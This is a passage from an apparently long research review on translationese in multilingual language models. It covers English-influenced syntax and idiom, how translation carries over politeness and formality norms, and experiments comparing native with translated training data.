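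The English sentence had the strongest effect where OPUS-MT had translated literally. Without it, the best model from each of three families preferred the literal version in 37 to 45 per cent of cases. With the English sentence and ten lines of context, the range was 54 to 71 per cent. An assistant answering a Swedish question has no English sentence to work from, so it should be less likely to write literal phrases, unless it has learned them from translated training data.

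The 16 models were eight base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which allows a rough check on the effect of SFT. Six of the eight instruction-tuned models chose the human version more often than their base models did on the subtitles, but six chose it less often on the stricter set of book pairs. AI Sweden's model did worse on both after instruction tuning. On the book pairs it fell from 81.3 to 59.0 per cent, close to the original Llama 3's 56.7 per cent, so SFT on translated conversations had cancelled nearly all the improvement from Scandinavian pre-training on this test. But all four Gemma 3 models also fell on the book pairs, by 7 to 12 points, and it is unclear how much translated text their SFT data contain, so such falls may be partly a general effect of SFT.

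### An "accent" across thousands of texts

Comparing pairs of sentences can't show that a model overuses an acceptable construction. Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, therefore compared large collections of text. They consider a model's writing natural if a group of native speakers could have produced its texts as a whole.

The first measure compares vocabulary using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M). Here P is the distribution of words in the human texts, Q is the distribution in the model's texts, and M is the average of the two. D(P‖M) is the sum of P(w) log(P(w)/M(w)) over all words w. The divergence is zero if each word is equally frequent in both sets of texts, and it rises as the two distributions diverge.

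For syntax, a parser links the words of each sentence into a tree by their grammatical relations. The researchers compare two trees by counting matching parts of speech, then matching combinations of a word and its neighbours in the tree, then slightly larger combinations. The syntactic divergence is the average similarity within the human texts, plus the average within the model's texts, minus twice the average between the two groups. It is also zero if the groups have the same mix of structures.

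Guo and colleagues selected 3,722 popular subjects with Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and French. They had six instruction-tuned models describe each subject in all three languages. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 7 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers also compared separate samples of human text with each other to see how much human writing varies.

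In English, the best model's vocabulary diverged from human writing by 23.3 per cent, almost matching the 23.1 per cent divergence between human samples. The gap was wider for the best model in French (28.7 per cent against 24.3) and Chinese (33.3 against 25.9). Syntax differed clearly from human writing in all three languages, including English, so high syntactic divergence alone is not a sign of English influence.

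The sentence structures in Llama 3.1's Chinese were more similar to human English than to human Chinese, which is evidence of an accent. For instance, English normally puts "and" between two adjectives, where Chinese often has no conjunction. In samples of 40,000 sequences of the same length, the English pattern appeared 37 times in native English, 4 times in native Chinese and 22 times in Llama's Chinese. A pattern of pronoun, auxiliary and verb, typical of English passives such as "he was named", appeared 175 times in native English, 10 times in native Chinese and 56 times in Llama's Chinese.

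All six models had already been through pre-training and SFT, so the study cannot show which stage caused the accent. Qwen's developers are Chinese, yet their models wrote less natural Chinese than Llama 3.1 did. Guo and colleagues suspect that synthetic text in Qwen's pre-training is responsible, but the data are not public. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* also finds that models' own writing resembles translationese, especially in languages other than English. Models are better at avoiding conspicuously odd words than subtler features of translationese, and the researchers attribute this difference to training on human preferences. They leave open whether the models learned translationese from translated data or produce it through something like an internal translation from English.

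### Training a model to avoid the accent

Guo and colleagues also tried to reduce the accent with preference data. They took Chinese answers written by people, had a language model translate them into English and back, and labelled the original as the better answer. Round-trip translation keeps most of the content but adds translationese, so preferring the original mainly rewards natural language. To make sure of this, they discarded pairs that were nearly identical and pairs whose wording overlapped so little that the meaning might have changed.

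They then trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The clearest gain was in Llama's answers to general questions, where syntactic divergence fell from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. Lexical divergence in those answers hardly changed, from 28.05 to 28.01. Qwen improved a little on both measures in essays and answers. One version of Llama used slightly less natural vocabulary in essays after training. Scores on a Chinese knowledge test did not fall.

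For example, before the training, Llama ended a story about a table tennis contest with a Chinese version of "the winner was announced", a passive that is correct but rare in Chinese. After the training, it ended the story with the fastest player winning the championship.

The method still depends on native answers, because one answer in every pair must be natural. Guo and colleagues found no untranslated open French instruction dataset, and the Aya Dataset had only 958 French examples left after they removed the short ones. Human readers also have not confirmed their results. Annotators found it hard to judge naturalness from single texts, as did the readers in Tirkkonen-Condit's experiment with translations.

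### English constructions before and after SFT

Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models in *I play of the cello* and found that base models were not generally much more idiomatic than instruction-tuned ones. We would expect them to be if SFT on translated data were the main source of unidiomatic language.

The CALQUE test is named after the linguistic term for a word-for-word borrowing. French speakers say *Je joue du violoncelle*, with a preposition, while English speakers say "I play the cello". CALQUE includes the wrong version in each language, *Je joue le violoncelle* and "I play of the cello", to test borrowing in both directions. It has 5,583 pairs in English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese, Chinese and Japanese. The sentences are about body parts, everyday activities and sensory experience, and native speakers confirmed which version they preferred.

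Nakai and colleagues scored each sentence S with (log p(S) − log p₁(S)) / |S|, where p(S) is the sentence's probability under the model, p₁(S) is the product of the general frequencies of its tokens, and |S| is its length. They used this score instead of perplexity because it corrects for rare words as well as length. A model fails on a pair if the borrowed construction scores higher.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b failed on 8.8 per cent of the English pairs, 19.9 per cent of the French, 53.4 per cent of the Swedish and 65.7 per cent of the Portuguese. Swedish speakers say they brushed "the teeth" (*Jag borstade tänderna*), but 25 of the 28 models trained mainly on English preferred *Jag borstade mina tänder*, "I brushed my teeth". The failure rates overstate how often models fail in a language overall, because the researchers looked for constructions among patterns that one multilingual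 model often got wrong.

To test whether the models were simply bad at recognising odd sentences outside English, the researchers also borrowed constructions from German, Swedish, French, Portuguese and Chinese into Japanese. The models were generally better at rejecting these than at rejecting those from English, so the influence seems to come from English in particular.

Nakai and colleagues then ran a regression for each of four model families to find what was associated with a stronger preference for the native construction. The strength of the native speakers' own preference consistently predicted it, while model size and instruction tuning had only small associations with it. For instance, the 22-billion-parameter EuroLLM failed on 43.9 per cent of the Swedish pairs as a base model and 44.3 per cent after instruction tuning. The failure rate of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus went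 from 42.3 to 43.2 per cent.

Gemma 4 is an exception. The 12B version failed on 38.6 per cent of the Swedish pairs before instruction tuning and 61.4 per cent after it, but its failures in English also rose, from 6.2 to 52.8 per cent. A model tuned for conversation may give erratic probabilities to isolated sentences. This is a more plausible explanation than translated data, since translation from English can hardly have taught the model to prefer "I play of the cello". The same problem could have affected Kunz's results after SFT, but the 8B model there remained almost perfect on swapped and missing words, so its probabilities had not become erratic in general.

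### Why both findings can be true

The large loss of idiom associated with translated SFT data in Swedish is compatible with the small association with instruction tuning in CALQUE. Kunz examined models whose SFT data were known to be translated into Swedish. Nakai and colleagues counted models as instruction-tuned whatever data their developers used, which may include English, native, translated and generated data in unknown proportions. If only a small part of the mixture was translated into Swedish, the average effect of instruction tuning could be small even if translated data are harmful.

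The base models in CALQUE also had less room to get worse. EuroLLM and Apertus already failed on more than 40 per cent of the Swedish pairs before instruction tuning, not far from chance. AI Sweden's model chose the idiomatic sentence in 82 per cent of Kunz's stricter pairs before SFT, so SFT could weaken a preference that the other models may never have had. The tests also measure different things. CALQUE tests how a sentence fits together, which lies somewhere between the preference for idiomatic phrasing over translationese, which suffered most in Kunz's 8B model, and basic grammar, which suffered least.

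Base models have high failure rates, so pre-training must itself be a source of English constructions. Pre-training made a large difference in two 13-billion-parameter models built from Llama 2, one further pre-trained in Japanese (Swallow) and the other in Chinese. The Japanese model failed on 37.8 per cent of the Japanese pairs and 54.4 per cent of the Chinese pairs. The Chinese model failed on 63.6 per cent of the Japanese pairs and 41.2 per cent of the Chinese pairs.

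Pre-training could teach a model to write *Jag borstade mina tänder* in two ways. The model may carry the English construction over into Swedish by itself, or it may have read the sentence on Swedish web pages translated from English. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that CALQUE does not distinguish between them.

### Translated text in pre-training

*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* isolates the effect of translated pre-training text more directly and, unlike Kunz's SFT experiment, has a native control. It trains small English models (125 million parameters) on text that Gemma 3 translated into English from 24 languages, the reverse of the usual direction, and compares them with models trained on the same amount of native English. English has better tests than most languages, and translation into English is comparatively easy, so the effects may well be larger for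 translations into smaller languages.

With one gigabyte of training text, the model trained on native English had a perplexity of 15.3 on native web text (lower is better). The best model trained on translations, which were from Swedish, had 21.0. On minimal pairs testing English grammar, the native model scored between 75 and 76 per cent, the Swedish-based model 74.4 and the Javanese-based model 69.0. Native and translated data had led to similar grammar scores with only 100 megabytes of text, and the disadvantage of translations appeared when the models had more text to learn from.

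Models scored better on grammar when the source language's syntax was similar to that of English, with a correlation of 0.61. Translation quality strongly predicted perplexity but not grammar scores, so a better translation system might make the text more predictable overall without removing the grammatical traces of the source language. A model trained on translations from one language also tended to have lower perplexity on translations from similar languages, though the correlation was weak. The "dialects" in the paper's title are these shared traces.

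The difference in perplexity is partly due to subject matter, since the translated texts cover different subjects from native English web text. Those from Telugu, for example, are unusually full of people's names. These models are also tiny by present standards, and larger ones may be more robust.

For languages with little text, translated pre-training data may still be useful. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) reports that models with 1.7 billion parameters scored much higher on standard multilingual benchmarks when trained on translated rather than native text. But their fluency depended on the translation system. Another language model judged their freely written continuations, and it rated the models trained on translations by two versions of the large system Tower+ above the one trained on translations by OPUS-MT. This difference mostly did not show up in the multiple-choice benchmark scores.

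## Whether translation carries over English conversational norms

Along with English constructions and idioms, a model trained on translated data may learn English speakers' conversational norms, that is, their expectations about politeness, formality and directness. A Japanese assistant trained on such data might write correct sentences but turn down a request as directly as an American colleague would. This can happen only if the English data reflects those norms, translation preserves them, and the model follows them when it answers users.

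The evidence for these three links is uneven. Researchers have measured the second link directly and found that translation keeps some English habits but changes or flattens others. The evidence is weakest for the third, because no published study appears to have trained one copy of a model on native data and another on translated data, then compared their conversational habits.

### The norms in question

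Cross-cultural pragmatics is the study of how people in different cultures use and interpret language, often by comparing speech acts such as requests, refusals and apologies, which exist in every language but take different forms. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) explains that some of these acts threaten a person's "face", the public image that everyone tries to maintain. A request imposes on the other person and an apology admits a fault, so speakers adjust their wording to limit the damage. Researchers can describe these adjustments by their formality, directness (how openly speakers state what they want) and mitigation (softening or strengthening an act). For example, "I was wondering if you could present a week earlier" is a softened request.

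Forms of address are the most visible case. An American employee may address a supervisor by first name in an email, while a Japanese employee would normally use the family name and a job title such as *buchō* (department head). In Korean, the choice extends to the ending of each sentence. *LoCar* (2026), a test for in-car assistants, covers the three most common of Korean's six traditional speech levels. The most casual of the three, used with close friends and family, has endings such as *-hae* and *-eo*. Japanese honorifics also depend on whose action a verb describes, and *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that speakers who mix up the respectful and humble forms can sound rude.

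Refusals can be less direct in Japanese than in English. An English-speaking assistant typically writes something like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a Japanese speaker who declines with *chotto...* ("a little...") and leaves the rest unsaid. Even an apparent yes can be a refusal. A Japanese colleague who doubts that a report will be ready by 5 p.m. may still say that it is possible when asked. Japanese writers also use apologies differently, often putting one before a request or an objection when they have done nothing wrong.

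Assistants also often open with "Great question!", which is a compliment. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) describes *taarof*, an Iranian system of ritual politeness that covers compliments and offers. People deflect compliments while the other person repeats them, and refuse offers before accepting. If a taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying. Replying "That's very kind, thank you so much!" sounds polite in English, but under *taarof* it accepts the offer too soon.

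### Whose manners English datasets contain

American emails show the expected habits. Tenzer and colleagues asked employees of a large technology company to write five emails to a supervisor. The writers used first names throughout and relied heavily on "I". But these are emails between people, and nobody seems to have analysed the large English instruction datasets in the same way.

Language models wrote many of the answers in those datasets, and models don't write English as people do. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays that people wrote themselves with essays written with a language model. The essays written with a model had half as many pronouns, 14 per cent more nouns and 33 per cent more adjectives, and argued less from personal experience. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that when the context doesn't call for a particular register, models write rather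 formally, in English close to what they produce for news and schools.

Answers written by hand can have the same problem. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025), which covers the data for a family of Polish models, describes the style of model answers as a new register that people who write training examples have had to learn. The conversational norms in English datasets are therefore partly those of an assistant. A translated answer that sounds stiff and impersonal to a Polish reader may have sounded much the same to an American reading the original.

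### How translation changes politeness and formality

Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, tested whether polite text stays polite after translation. They used Wikipedia editors' messages that native speakers of English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese had rated for politeness. They also used texts in several languages rated for formality and intimacy (how close the writer seems to the reader). For each language and style, they trained a model to predict native speakers' ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

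The style alignment score, A = r(C₁(X), C₂(T(X))), is the correlation r between the ratings of a set of texts X and the ratings of their translations T(X). C₁ and C₂ are the rating models for the two languages. Of six systems, Google Translate did best, with an average score of 0.58. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did comparably well, and two smaller systems did clearly worse.

A correlation shows whether the politer originals become the politer translations, but not whether the overall level of politeness stays the same. If every translation scored 0.2 below its original, A would still be 1. The spread of scores is therefore more informative here. Politeness scores had a standard deviation of 0.23 for native Spanish texts and 0.17 for Spanish translations from English. The corresponding figures were 0.20 and 0.09 in Japanese, and 0.20 and 0.13 in Chinese. Very rude and very polite texts were rare among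 the translations, which clustered around neutral.

Some of this narrowing may come from the rating models, which have a typical error of 0.157 for politeness and may give fewer extreme scores to unfamiliar text. Even so, the result doesn't fit the simplest version of the second link, in which translation transfers English politeness unchanged. A dataset narrowed by translation would show a model fewer of the differences between addressing a professor and addressing a friend. Common measures of translation quality would not reveal this narrowing, since they correlated with each other but not positively with style alignment.

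Havaldar and colleagues also developed a remedy, RASTA (Retrieval-Augmented STylistic Alignment), which chooses native examples to guide each translation. The method represents texts as vectors, so that similar texts lie close together. Let μ(ja, S) be the average vector of native Japanese texts with politeness level S, and μ(en→ja, S) the average for English texts of that level translated into Japanese. The researchers subtract the shift from English to translated Japanese from the shift from English to native Japanese:

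(μ(ja, S) − μ(en, S)) − (μ(en→ja, S) − μ(en, S)) = μ(ja, S) − μ(en→ja, S)

The English terms cancel, which leaves the difference between native and translated Japanese at the same level of politeness. RASTA adds this difference to the vector of the text to be translated, finds the five native Japanese texts closest to the result, and puts them in the translation prompt as examples.

With GPT-4, average alignment for politeness was 0.53 with a plain prompt, 0.60 with a detailed request to preserve the style, and 0.70 with RASTA. For formality, the scores were 0.48, 0.64 and 0.75. For intimacy, RASTA scored only slightly higher than the detailed request, at 0.55 compared with 0.53. RASTA also restored some of the lost variety in politeness.

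Eighteen bilingual annotators judged that RASTA's translations preserved style better than translations made with the detailed request in 61 per cent of comparisons for politeness and 63 per cent for formality. This is a modest preference over the 50 per cent expected by chance, but the alternative was strong. RASTA needs native texts rated by native speakers, so it is least useful in languages with the least data. Havaldar and colleagues tested it on forum posts and messages, not on training data for assistants.

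### What the translation prompt can change

Tenzer and colleagues looked more closely at particular habits. Their five emails asked for a deadline extension, declined an event outside working hours, disagreed with a timeline, apologised for incorrect data, and thanked the supervisor for approving a proposal. GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese with three prompts. The plain prompt only asked for a translation. The audience prompt told the model to act as an experienced business translator, explained that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a respectful tone. The instructional prompt added rules of Japanese business etiquette, such as using job titles, opening and closing formulas, honorifics and indirect refusals.

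A Japanese native speaker counted the relevant features in all 15 translations, and 50 others used a seven-point scale to rate how appropriate each translation was.

| Feature | English | Plain | Audience | Instructional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Family names | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Acts framed from the writer's side ("I...") | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
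| Attempts to secure agreement in advance | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Intensifiers, mostly of thanks and apology | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Self-deprecation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average appropriateness (1 to 7) | – | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |

The translation from the plain prompt kept the American first names and only added a polite suffix, *-san* or *-sama*. It also kept some attempts to secure agreement, such as thanking the supervisor in advance for understanding. But it dropped the pronoun "I", as Japanese normally does, and used honorific verb forms for requests. Even a plain translation therefore adopted conventions of ordinary Japanese grammar, but it was less likely to change whom the writer named and how, or what the writer said.

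The audience prompt replaced first names with family names, strengthened the thanks and apologies, and removed the advance thanks. The instructional prompt added job titles and full names in the signature, which explains the five first names in the table. It also added a mention of *watashi no kakunin-busoku*, "my failure to check properly", to the request for an extension. Directness changed little with any of the prompts, although the instructional prompt explicitly mentioned it. However, each version had only about five acts coded for directness.

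The Japanese readers already found the plain translations fairly appropriate. The instructional prompt raised their average rating by only 0.31 points, and its advantage over the audience prompt was not statistically significant. The comparison included no emails written by Japanese employees, so the ratings don't show how far the best translations fell short of native ones.

A single line in a translation prompt can set the conversational style of a whole dataset. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, a reviewer complained that too many English words remained in the Hindi training data, so the researchers told the translating model to use everyday Hindi and to prefer common words to formal ones from Sanskrit or Urdu. This fixed the problem but also made the register informal. The prompt for the other languages contained no such guidance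 and mainly specified the file format.

Even with a better translation system, a developer who translates thousands of English answers still has to decide which ones should be formal. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports that human evaluators found an early version of Cohere's translation model weak at tone, formality and idioms. The team then collected authentic social texts in eight languages, including Korean, Polish and Japanese. A language model labelled each text as formal, informal or neither, and a translation system translated it into English. Cohere's model learned to translate the English back into the original text, with an instruction that named the level of formality, so it can learn native ways of being formal.

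### Whether a trained model adopts the manners in its data

The closest evidence on the third link comes from the Polish project. In a Polish email, a comma follows the greeting and the next line begins with a lower-case letter, unlike in English. Polish also uses no comma between the closing formula and the signature. Early versions of the PLLuM models alternated between Polish and English conventions. Pęzik and colleagues report that fewer than 100 well-written emails in the instruction data were enough to make the model follow the Polish conventions.

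Later, the team trained the models on preference data, many of whose answers came from other models trained mostly on English. Some English habits then returned, including the punctuation. This suggests that a small amount of data can establish a convention and later data can undo it. But Pęzik and colleagues give no counts for either change and did not train a version on translated emails. Comma use is also easier to learn than how deferential to be.

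Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 450 scenarios about *taarof*, a norm of politeness, and trained Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on 532 examples of appropriate and inappropriate answers. They report improvements of 21.8 per cent with SFT and 42.3 per cent with DPO. A few hundred examples can thus change how a model responds to an offer or a compliment, which makes the third link plausible. However, these examples were chosen to teach *taarof*, and the test used similar scenarios. An ordinary translated dataset shows manners only incidentally, in recipes, summaries and programming questions.

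The same study also gives reason not to blame English manners too quickly. When given English descriptions of scenes in Iran, the five models tested gave the expected answer in only 34 to 42 per cent of the scenarios that called for *taarof*, compared with 81.8 per cent for native Persian speakers and 42.3 per cent for non-Iranians. Translating the scenarios into Persian raised every model's score by between 11 and 33 points, with DeepSeek V3 going from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent. The models evidently had some knowledge of Persian manners that the English prompts did not bring out.

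*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) found a related effect in more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Eight models answered 600 requests for advice about colleagues, friends, partners and families in 12 languages other than English, and also in English while playing a native speaker of each language. The non-English answers were more formal and more considerate of the other person's feelings. In one case, a user complained that her boyfriend always responds to criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested telling him that she hoped he wouldn't hear her words as an attack, while its English answer in the role of a Korean speaker suggested demanding that he take responsibility.

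So models do not apply the same manners in every language. This doesn't show that their Korean advice suits Koreans, and Won and Hu say that their results are not evidence about real language communities. They also translated all the answers into English before scoring them, which removes the Korean speech levels and, if Havaldar and colleagues are right, may flatten the style further. The questions came from an English-language forum, and Won and Hu did not examine the models' training data.

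### English-heavy pre-training and house style

Pęzik and colleagues attribute English habits in models' Polish mainly to pre-training, because they argue that models transfer conventions from the languages they have seen most. Their example is a GPT-4-style email that opens with a Polish version of "I hope this message finds you in good health", which is grammatical but sounds unidiomatic. A model could write this sentence without having seen a translated Polish email in its instruction data. Similarly, the models that Guo and colleagues studied may have acquired their English "accent" before SFT.

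The team's results give some support to the importance of pre-training. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 38.67 per cent on a test of Polish language and culture after training on the Polish instructions alone, and 65.17 per cent with additional Polish pre-training before the instructions. The test measures knowledge rather than conversational norms, but a model seems unlikely to learn a language's norms from instructions when it has read little of that language.

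Another possible cause is a house style. Developers decide how long, warm or cautious an assistant's answers should be, and apply that decision to all languages through their guidelines and choice of training examples. The people or models that rank answers also influence the style. A German assistant that praises every question may do so because it follows the same guidelines as the English version. Comparing the assistant's English with that of ordinary English speakers could help check this. If the habit is common in the assistant's English but rare in theirs, it is hardly an English norm. The formal, impersonal style that *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* describes in LLM writing fits this pattern.

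These explanations can all be true at once. A model may read mostly English in pre-training, learn from translated answers in SFT, and then receive higher scores for a style chosen in California. A bad Polish email would look much the same whatever the cause, so collecting examples will not identify the cause.

### What speakers want from an assistant

A more basic objection is that Japanese speakers may not share a single set of norms. In the *taarof* study, the 11 native Persian speakers agreed with each other 88.5 per cent of the time, even though the scenarios were written to have a right answer. Yin and colleagues note that social change has weakened traditional polite expressions in Chinese, so older and younger users may well expect different things.

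People may also want an assistant to speak differently from a person. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares messages that users wrote to an assistant with messages they wrote to people. A language model rated the messages to the assistant as shorter, more direct, less formal and less polite. If users omit honorifics when they write to an assistant, one that addresses them very deferentially could seem absurd.

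But people may want an assistant to answer in a different style from the one they use when writing to it. Yin and colleagues point out that Japanese shop staff almost always use honorific language with customers, even when a customer speaks casually. A Japanese user might well expect the same of an assistant. Translation could still carry over English norms, but an answer isn't automatically faulty because it differs from how native speakers write to each other.

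### The missing experiment

To test where a model's conversational norms come from, researchers could collect several thousand prompts written by Japanese speakers, including requests for advice, requests for emails, and requests for favours that an assistant should refuse. Japanese speakers would write one set of answers. English speakers would write a second set in response to English translations of the prompts, and a translation system would translate those answers into Japanese. The third set would be the Japanese speakers' answers translated into English and back. The researchers would match the answers for length and content as closely as possible, then train a copy of the same base model on each set.

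Comparing the models trained on the first and third sets would show how translation alone affects manners. A difference between the models trained on the second and third sets would point to the influence of the English-speaking authors, although the third set would have been translated twice. To keep a developer's house style from affecting the results, the writers should not see model answers or a developer's guidelines, and the models should not receive preference training. Repeating the experiment with a base model pre-trained on much more Japanese would show how much pre-training matters.

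Braun provides a method for testing forms of address. Each test item has two scenarios that differ only in the social situation, and the researcher checks whether the model's preferred continuation changes to suit it. TinySwallow, a Japanese model with 1.5 billion parameters, changed its choice correctly in 93 per cent of 56 items about honorifics. For refusals the figure was 43 per cent, but Braun attributes this to a flaw in the test, in which the more polite continuations also differed in length. Testing refusals therefore requires open-ended answers and human judges.

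The judges should be Japanese speakers of different ages who know that an assistant wrote the answers. A general politeness score would not be enough. In the *taarof* study, an automatic classifier rated 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's answers as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent were appropriate in Iran. If Japanese judges found the refusals of all three models equally blunt, translated instruction data could not be the cause, and pre-training would be the most likely one.

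## Controlled comparisons of native and translated instruction data

Researchers can measure how much translation harms an assistant's performance by training one copy of a base model on native instruction data and another on an equal amount of translated data, then giving both the same tests. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic comparison of this kind, in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Its base models date from 2023 and 2024 and are weak by present standards. The study is still useful because it covers many types of test, and whether translation seems harmful depends largely on the test.

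### The first comparison

The native data came from the Aya Dataset, which fluent speakers wrote. Its training split has 3,854 Spanish, 423 Russian and 3,944 Chinese examples. For the translated data, Chen and colleagues drew samples of the same sizes from the dataset's English examples and translated them separately with Google Translate and Command R, a language model from Cohere. This gave them three training sets for each language.

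They trained eight base models: Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Gemma with 2 and 7 billion, and Qwen 1.5 in five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In the main experiment, they trained each copy on only one language so that examples in other languages could not affect the result.

The design keeps the base model, the amount of data and the training procedure the same, but the content of the data differs. Chinese contributors chose different subjects than English-speaking contributors did, and they may also have preferred different kinds of tasks or shorter answers. Any of these differences could affect the scores.

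Three of the tests are native. For TyDi QA, Russian speakers wrote questions about articles, and the F1 score measures how many words a model's answer shares with the reference answer. CMMLU and C-Eval contain multiple-choice exam questions from Chinese sources. Among the translated tests, XQuAD requires a model to find an answer in a passage, and MGSM consists of school maths problems. Human translators translated both from English, and ChatGPT translated a third test, MMLU.

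The researchers also used open questions from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. For each language, they used 50 questions that people had translated from English and 50 that users had written in that language. Two language models, GPT-4-Turbo and Command R+, rated each answer from 1 to 5, so the total for 50 answers can range from 50 to 250.

The table shows the results for Qwen1.5-14B, the largest model, averaged over the languages in each test.

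| Test | Native data | Translated by Command R | Translated by Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA, native (F1) | 34.4 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| CMMLU, native (% correct) | 78.2 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| XQuAD, translated (% exact match) | 36.5 | 28.5 | 26.4 |
| MGSM, translated (% correct) | 52.8 | 49.1 | 52.1 |
| MMLU, translated (% correct) | 58.3 | 56.3 | 56.1 |
| Translated open questions, GPT-4-Turbo | 204.2 | 152.7 | 140.0 |
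| Translated open questions, Command R+ | 170.3 | 161.3 | 162.0 |
| Native open questions, GPT-4-Turbo | 182.3 | 205.5 | 188.8 |
| Native open questions, Command R+ | 167.7 | 178.0 | 175.0 |

Native data gave all eight models a higher score than either translated set on XQuAD and CMMLU, and gave five of them a higher score on TyDi QA. It had no consistent advantage on MGSM or translated MMLU. Gemma 7B, for example, solved 32.5 per cent of the MGSM maths problems after training on native data and 36.8 per cent after training on Google's translations.

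XQuAD shows a difference between native and translated training data even though the test itself is translated. Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference also appears when a model has to write its answer instead of choosing one. Exact match gives no credit for "in 1897" if the reference is "1897", but extra words do not explain the gap. When the researchers accepted any output that contained the reference answer, the gap for Qwen1.5-14B was even larger, with scores of 58.1 per cent for native data and 42.4 and 46.1 per cent for the translations.

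Chen and colleagues also expected the gap to be larger for stronger models, because a weak model gets most questions wrong whatever its training data. They found a strong correlation between a model's score with native data and the size of the gap on XQuAD and the open questions, and a weak one on the three native tests. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the gap is N − T, where N is the native score and T is the average of the two translated scores, so N is in both of the quantities being correlated. When N and T vary equally across models and have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between N and N − T is √((1 − ρ)/2). This is positive for any ρ below 1, even if native data gives strong models no extra benefit. The researchers' expectation may still be right, since the XQuAD gap ranged from 1 point for Gemma 2B to more than 11 for Qwen1.5-7B.

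### Conflicting results on open questions

On translated questions, GPT-4-Turbo rated the answers of all eight models higher after training on native data than after training on translated data. Qwen1.5-14B scored 51.5 points higher with native data than with Command R's translations, or about one point per answer on the five-point scale. Taken alone, this result would suggest that native data makes a much better assistant.

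The results on native questions contradict that conclusion. On these questions, GPT-4-Turbo gave Qwen1.5-14B its lowest score when it was trained on native data, and the other models show no consistent pattern. The results are the opposite of what two possible explanations for the benefit of native data would predict. If native examples helped because they contained local knowledge, their advantage should be greatest on questions that local users wrote. If training and test data merely need to resemble each other, models trained on translated data should have done comparatively well on translated questions.

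Part of the reversal comes from Russian, where there were only 423 training examples. Qwen1.5-14B scored 144 on the native Russian questions after native training and 206.5 after training on Command R's translations. In Spanish, native training scored slightly higher, with 206 against 194 and 177 for the two translated sets, but in Chinese it scored lower than both.

The results also differ between judges. On the translated questions, native training led by only 8 or 9 points for Qwen1.5-14B when Command R+ was the judge. No human readers rated the answers, so we cannot tell which judge was more accurate. Chen and colleagues note that the judges may have been trained on translated data. They chose judges other than the two translation systems to avoid bias, though Command R+ and Command R come from the same company.

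*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) describes a way to test whether a judge favours translationese. The judge compares a human-written answer with a round-trip translation of it, in both orders, for 200 examples in each of 30 languages. A bias toward translationese would hide some of the harm of translated training. That could explain the results on the native questions, but not why GPT-4-Turbo so strongly preferred native training on the translated ones.

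### How a translated test hides the harm

A developer who translates both the training data and the test may not discover how translation has affected the model. The test covers subjects that interest English speakers, so a model that would answer questions about Chinese law badly loses no points for it. The training data and the test may also contain the same translation artefacts, which the model has adapted to in training.

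*The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) summarises the classic demonstration by Artetxe and colleagues (2020). In an inference test, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences often share words in English, but machine-translating them separately can reduce that overlap. In German, for example, "car" may become *Auto* in one sentence and *Wagen* in the other. A model trained on pairs with the same defect can exploit it and score higher on the translated test without understanding German any better. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites similar evidence from Park and colleagues (2024) that adapting to such defects inflated scores.

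Errors in translated tests also lower scores. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates that accuracy is about 6 to 8 percentage points lower on questions with a translation error. These losses can obscure a difference between two models, particularly one of only two or three points.

In their Chinese experiments, Chen and colleagues tested the same eight models on a native exam, CMMLU, and a translated one, the Chinese version of MMLU. On average, native training data led translated data by 2.7 points on CMMLU and 1.5 on MMLU. Native data beat both translated sets for all eight models on CMMLU, but for only four on MMLU. The advantage was therefore smaller and less consistent on the translated exam, but it did not disappear. For Qwen1.5-14B, it was larger on MMLU, at 3.4 points compared with 2.2 on CMMLU.

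The test lacks questions that a Spanish speaker might have asked, and a better translation would not have helped much. Chen and colleagues also used a professionally translated version of MMLU, and the scores were almost the same. After training on native data, Qwen1.5-14B answered 58.1 per cent of the Spanish questions correctly in ChatGPT's translation and 57.8 per cent in the professional one.

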